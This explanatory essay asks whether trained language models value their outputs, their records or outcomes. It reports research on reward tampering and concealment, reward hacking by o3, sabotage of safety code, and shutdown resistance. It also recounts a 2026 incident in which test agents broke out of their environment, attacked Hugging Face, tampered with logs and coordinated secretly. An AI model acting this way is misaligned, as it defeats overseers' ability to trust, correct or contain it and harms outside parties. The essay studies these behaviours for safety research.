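Most AI systems in use today have no utility function in their source code. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. If such a system values its own outputs, either as formal outputs or as physical records, it learned to do so in training, and nobody can find this out by reading the code.

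### Tokens and transcripts

A language model takes a text and gives a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word from a fixed list. A program called the sampler draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. The history h is the text so far, the action a is the chosen token, and π(a | h) is the probability the model gave that token.

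A language-model agent can also use tools. It writes a request to open a file or run a program, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes into the text. You can treat the whole request as one action or each of its tokens as a separate one.

The formal output is harder to identify here than it was for twitch-bot. The network returns a list of probabilities, and the token also depends on the sampler's random number. Suppose "yes" has value 1, every other token has value 0, and the network gives "yes" a probability of 70%. If the abstract reading refers to the token, the utility is 1 or 0, depending on the draw. If it refers to the list of probabilities, a utility of 0.7 seems more appropriate.

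The transcript is also the agent's only lasting memory of what it did, unless it keeps notes elsewhere. The machine stores some intermediate results to save time, but it can recompute them from the text. If somebody changes a "no" in the transcript to "yes", the model continues from a text in which it answered "yes", even though on the abstract reading it still returned "no".

In *Prefill awareness* (March 2026), Africa tested whether language models can detect tampering with their message history. The ability was shallow and varied between models. A model that can't distinguish its own words from inserted ones can't act on the difference, whatever it values, just as a stamp collector that doesn't know about its counter can't try to change it.

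### Where the action enters training

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then often use reinforcement learning. The basic method, the policy gradient, changes the parameters θ after each action by

Δθ = α · R · ∇log π(a | h).

Here α is a small step size, R is the reward, and ∇log π(a | h) is the direction of parameter change that most increases the log-probability of the action taken. A positive reward therefore makes that action more likely in similar situations. For an answer of many tokens, the algorithm adds these terms over all the tokens. Practical versions also subtract a typical reward from R, so that worse-than-usual answers become less likely.

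The variable a represents the formal action. The reward R usually comes from a grader, often another program that reads a file, a test result or the transcript. So R depends on a physical record, which may not match the system's output.

Suppose the model outputs 0 or 1, and the grader gives a reward of 1 if a memory cell holds a 1. Let p be the probability of outputting 1, and let R₁ and R₀ be the average rewards after each output. If a single parameter controls p through the usual S-shaped curve, its average change is proportional to

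p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀).

With a reliable cell, R₁ = 1 and R₀ = 0, so the model learns to output 1. If the cell flips 90% of the time, R₁ = 0.1 and R₀ = 0.9. At p = 0.5 the expression is 0.25 × (0.1 − 0.9) = −0.2, so the model learns to output 0. The physical agent in the hardening example did the same with such a cell.

The action in the formula comes from a record too, because the training program usually looks it up in a stored transcript. It then matters which copy is wrong. Suppose the model outputs 0:

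| Fault | Action that training credits | Reward | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | No change |
| The grader's copy shows 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 becomes more likely |
| Both the grader's and the training program's copies show 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 becomes more likely |

Training therefore strengthens outputs that lead to good records, but it can do this without producing a policy that values records or anything else.

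### Is reward what the system wants?

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people confuse these two things. In the policy gradient, the reward R only scales an update that strengthens whatever computation led to the action, and R is usually not an input to the network. A can-collecting robot could finish training caring about cans, clear floors or the motion of dropping things into a bin, since all three earned the same reward.

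Turner concludes that a reward function isn't the same type of object as a utility function, because together with an environment it only produces a series of changes to a network. He therefore dislikes the term "base objective", which Hubinger and his co-authors used for the reward function in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), and suggests "cognitive-update-generator" instead.

One of those co-authors replied that this was a matter of terminology. Their paper describes a system that behaves well in training because it understands how training would otherwise change it, and that explanation makes sense only if reward reinforces existing computations. Another reply was that people often write reward functions as objectives, and that an agent like AIXI would maximise one directly. Turner accepts AIXI and other hand-built planners as exceptions, but doesn't expect anyone to reach general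 AI that way. He later reread *Utility ≠ Reward*, an earlier essay, and granted that at least some people had understood the point before he made it.

The same co-author had been telling people that reinforcement learning agents generally won't seize their reward signal unless the training environment gives them the chance. A coding agent is much more likely to get that chance than a robot, because it edits the same kinds of files its grader reads.

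The formula above shows that the push towards tampering depends on how likely tampering already is. Let p now be that probability, and suppose that tampering earns 1 and honest work earns 0.2 on average. At p = 0, training never pushes towards tampering. At p = 0.0001 the push is 0.00008, and at p = 0.5 it is 0.2, about 2,500 times stronger. A policy that has tampered only a few times can therefore seem honest for a long time and then quickly shift to tampering.

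### Why behaviour rarely settles the question

For any policy, Shah's construction gives a utility function which that policy maximises. AI Impacts (2021) makes the same point about any observed history, because the agent could rate that history above all others. One commenter under Shah's post calls the result the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the gunman who paints the target around his bullet holes.

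The difficulty remains even if you allow only simple utility functions. Take a coding agent that fixes bugs and passes its tests. It might value returning correct code, a log showing that the tests passed, or working software on the user's computer. Or it might have no goal and act from learned habits. As long as correct code passes the tests and reaches the user, the agent would behave the same way in all four cases.

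To separate the two readings, an experimenter has to break these links and let the agent change the record at a penalty. Suppose that an output of 1 is valued and takes effort worth 0.3, while an output of 0 takes no effort. The record is wrong 20% of the time. For a penalty of 0.1, the agent can make the record show a 1 regardless of its output.

| Choice | Utility if the agent values its formal output | Utility if it values the record |
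|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Output 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Buy the false record, output 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Buy the false record, output 0 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

The first agent declines to buy the false record and does the work. The second buys it and skips the work, and should keep doing so at any price below 0.5. A switch near that price would be much better evidence than a single purchase, so it is worth varying the price.

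An agent that cares about the user's result also declines, provided the output reaches the user by another route. Suppose that route fails 20% of the time, and a second offer would repair it in exchange for 0.1 units of utility. The agent that cares about the user accepts, while the agent that values only its formal output declines.

An agent may also refuse because it doesn't understand the offer, suspects a test, or learned in training that falsifying records is wrong. To check for the last cause, the experimenter can offer a change that makes the record accurate. An agent that values the record should trade up to 0.2 for that change. A short horizon can also lead to refusal, because an agent that must trade for the false record one step before it gives its output will do so only if its discount factor is above 0.2.

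### Tampering by language models

Most experiments on language models have resembled the first offer without the prices. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious ways to cheat, then gave it access to a copy of the code that computed its reward. The model edited the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also tried to hide the edit. A model without the earlier training never edited the code in 100,000 trials. The rate is tiny, but nobody had trained the model on that kind of tampering.

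*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) tested two small models on three tasks. When a model's grade for its own work determined its reward, the grades rose without a matching rise in accuracy, especially for summaries. They rose less when the grade didn't affect the reward. This fits the policy gradient well, but the result doesn't show which reading is right, because the grade is both the model's output and the record that sets the reward.

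METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI's o3 cheated on tasks it was given after training. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), Von Arx, Chan and Barnes report that o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs on research engineering tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set of software tasks. The model could often read the scoring code for the research engineering tasks, which may explain much of the difference.

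An evaluation like this doesn't update the model after a run, so a false score can't reinforce anything, and the model must already have had the tendency. In *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, Byrnes gives two possible explanations for o3's lying and cheating. It may have got some answers right in training by cheating, so that training reinforced the cheating directly. Or its training may have been impossible to cheat in but taught it to pursue results ruthlessly, and this behavior then spread to situations where cheating works. Byrnes would call only the first "reward hacking", and notes that outsiders don't know whether it happened.

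*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025) comes closer to testing Turner's claim. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where the cheats worked. It learned to cheat and also began to misbehave elsewhere, trying to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials. In another version, they told the model in one line of the training prompt that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. Both models got high rewards for the same cheats, so the reward alone didn't determine what they learned.

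### Resisting shutdown

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they finished. In an early version, o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. In later experiments with more models, the interference rate reached 97% in some conditions.

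Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro and read its reasoning. The model seemed to treat the maths problems as its main job and the shutdown as an obstacle to it. When the researchers made clear in the instructions that allowing the shutdown took priority over the problems, both Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 stopped resisting. When they removed the conflict and just asked the models to shut themselves down, the models always obeyed.

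That last result counts against one picture from model B, in which a robot earns something for every further output and so always has a reason to stay on. Such a robot would resist shutdown whether or not it had unfinished problems. The result fits both an agent that wants to finish its present task and one that follows whichever instruction seems more important. Palisade's researchers reply that some models interfere even when the instructions explicitly forbid it, so ambiguous instructions may not explain every case.

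Neither group's results help much in choosing between formal outputs and records, because a shutdown prevents both the remaining answers and the remaining log entries.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), an early account, explained the attack as an attempt to cheat by an AI that thought the answer key might be on the company's servers.

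Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) later concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. They investigated for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI published its own findings on the same day as their report.

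The sequence of events supports their conclusion. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked across ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept such cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents in separate environments coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 joined the attack.

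An agent that valued only its formal output would have had no use for an altered log, and neither would one that wanted to solve the tasks properly. Of the candidates in the test, the agent that values the record fits best. The days of work may not show how strongly these agents value the record, because nobody knows whether effort counts against anything they value. The 700 agents also read one another's messages, so they aren't 700 independent observations.

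Others explain the conduct without assuming that the system has any special interest in records. A commenter on a post from Planned Obsolescence, a blog where one of the investigators gave a personal view, suggested that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task, and that hiding information or influencing the evaluator can help it do so. *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the agents as having an extremely narrow picture of their situation and thinking that the grader cares only about whether they reach the goal, even an impossible one. On that account, the agents may have wanted a good score themselves or just thought that somebody else wanted it.

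According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agents often recognised that hacking real companies had nothing to do with their assignment, and most carried on. Ignorance of the rules therefore doesn't explain much of their behaviour. Some also gave up their own chance of success in risky experiments for the group. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

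An agent that values only its own score has no reason to make such a sacrifice. If its score will be zero whatever it does, it is indifferent. It would prefer the sacrifice only if it gave some weight to the other agents' results or was following the group's instructions. The word "utility" in a message isn't good evidence of a utility function either, since language models learn from a lot of text that uses the word.

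The incident weakens one reason for expecting trained agents to ignore their hardware. Some researchers have argued that an agent could model its actions either as inputs to a simple, closed computation or as events in a computer on Earth. If its actions have never had a visible effect outside the computation, the closed model is simpler and fits its experience equally well, so the agent should prefer it. Agents that study their scorer and break into another company's systems don't use the closed model. Language models have also read about computers, companies and evaluations before they take their first action.

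The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes what METR wants to find out next, including whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced this behaviour. Knowing that would help decide between Byrnes's two explanations. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

### Does training on outcomes remove odd preferences?

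Later in 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky cited the Hugging Face attack in a comment under *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. He thinks Shah's post misses how the coherence argument works. Suppose an agent will pay a penny to swap a banana for an apple, a cherry for a banana, and an apple for a cherry. A trader can take it through all three swaps repeatedly, gaining three cents each round. You can always defend the agent by saying that it prefers histories with circular trades. But reinforcement learning based on later outcomes would penalize such an agent, so Yudkowsky argues that training would eliminate these preferences. Otherwise, he writes, the agents in July would have been too incoherent to get out.

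One reply divides the argument into two parts. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, for some reason that has to be supplied, and the second is that a highly competent agent of this sort will have the usual instrumental incentives. Its author considers training on later outcomes a good reason to believe the first part, and notes that companies already train AI systems that way. But this is a claim about how people build AI, and it isn't part of any theorem about coherent preferences. The author expects powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but still wants the premise stated because a gap in it might leave room for a safer design.

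Some of the disagreement was about what "coherence arguments" means. Another participant uses the term for a broad class of arguments that includes Yudkowsky's point about training. Shah's title is false under that usage, but it holds if the term covers only what follows from an agent satisfying its own preferences well.

The two sides also argued about a pretend stock market in a school. The pupils don't care how much play money they end up with, and trade only to make prices show their favourite numbers, so nobody takes the many easy profits. The objection was that these pupils would soon run out of money, leaving the market to those who trade sensibly. That is true if somebody in the room wants money, but the two sides disagree about whether the equivalent holds for AI systems.

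An agent can also avoid the trader's trap without ranking outcomes. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all*, a post from May 2026, discusses an agent that refuses any action that, combined with its earlier actions, would complete a losing circle of trades. Such an agent may still pay for the first two swaps, but it refuses the third, so the trader can't lead it round the circle repeatedly. Its preferences concern its history as well as where it ends up, so losing money in circles can't distinguish the two kinds of preference.

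In the discussion that followed his post, Shah wrote that reinforcement learning with deep neural networks was likely, though not beyond reasonable doubt, to produce strongly goal-directed systems. He gave Google Maps as an example of a planner without the usual instrumental incentives. A critic answered that Google Maps plans only within a map that somebody gave it, while a generally intelligent system has to build its own model of the world.

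The policy gradient gives some idea of which preferences training would remove. If a model chooses between two actions with rewards R₁ and R₀, and takes the first with probability p, training pushes it toward the first in proportion to p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀). Training therefore puts no consistent pressure on a preference that never changes the reward, and a model can keep preferring one of two phrasings that earn the same reward. Yudkowsky's argument does hold for a preference for running in circles, because acting on it wastes time and lowers the reward.

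Training on outcomes also works against some preferences that people would like an AI to have. Suppose an agent avoids a forbidden shortcut and earns 0.7 on average, while the shortcut would earn 1. Whenever the agent tries the shortcut, training makes it less likely to avoid the shortcut in future. If the grader notices the shortcut and gives it 0, training has the opposite effect. Whether training on outcomes preserves a preference about how to act depends on what the grader can see, and the agents in July spent days working on what the grader could see.
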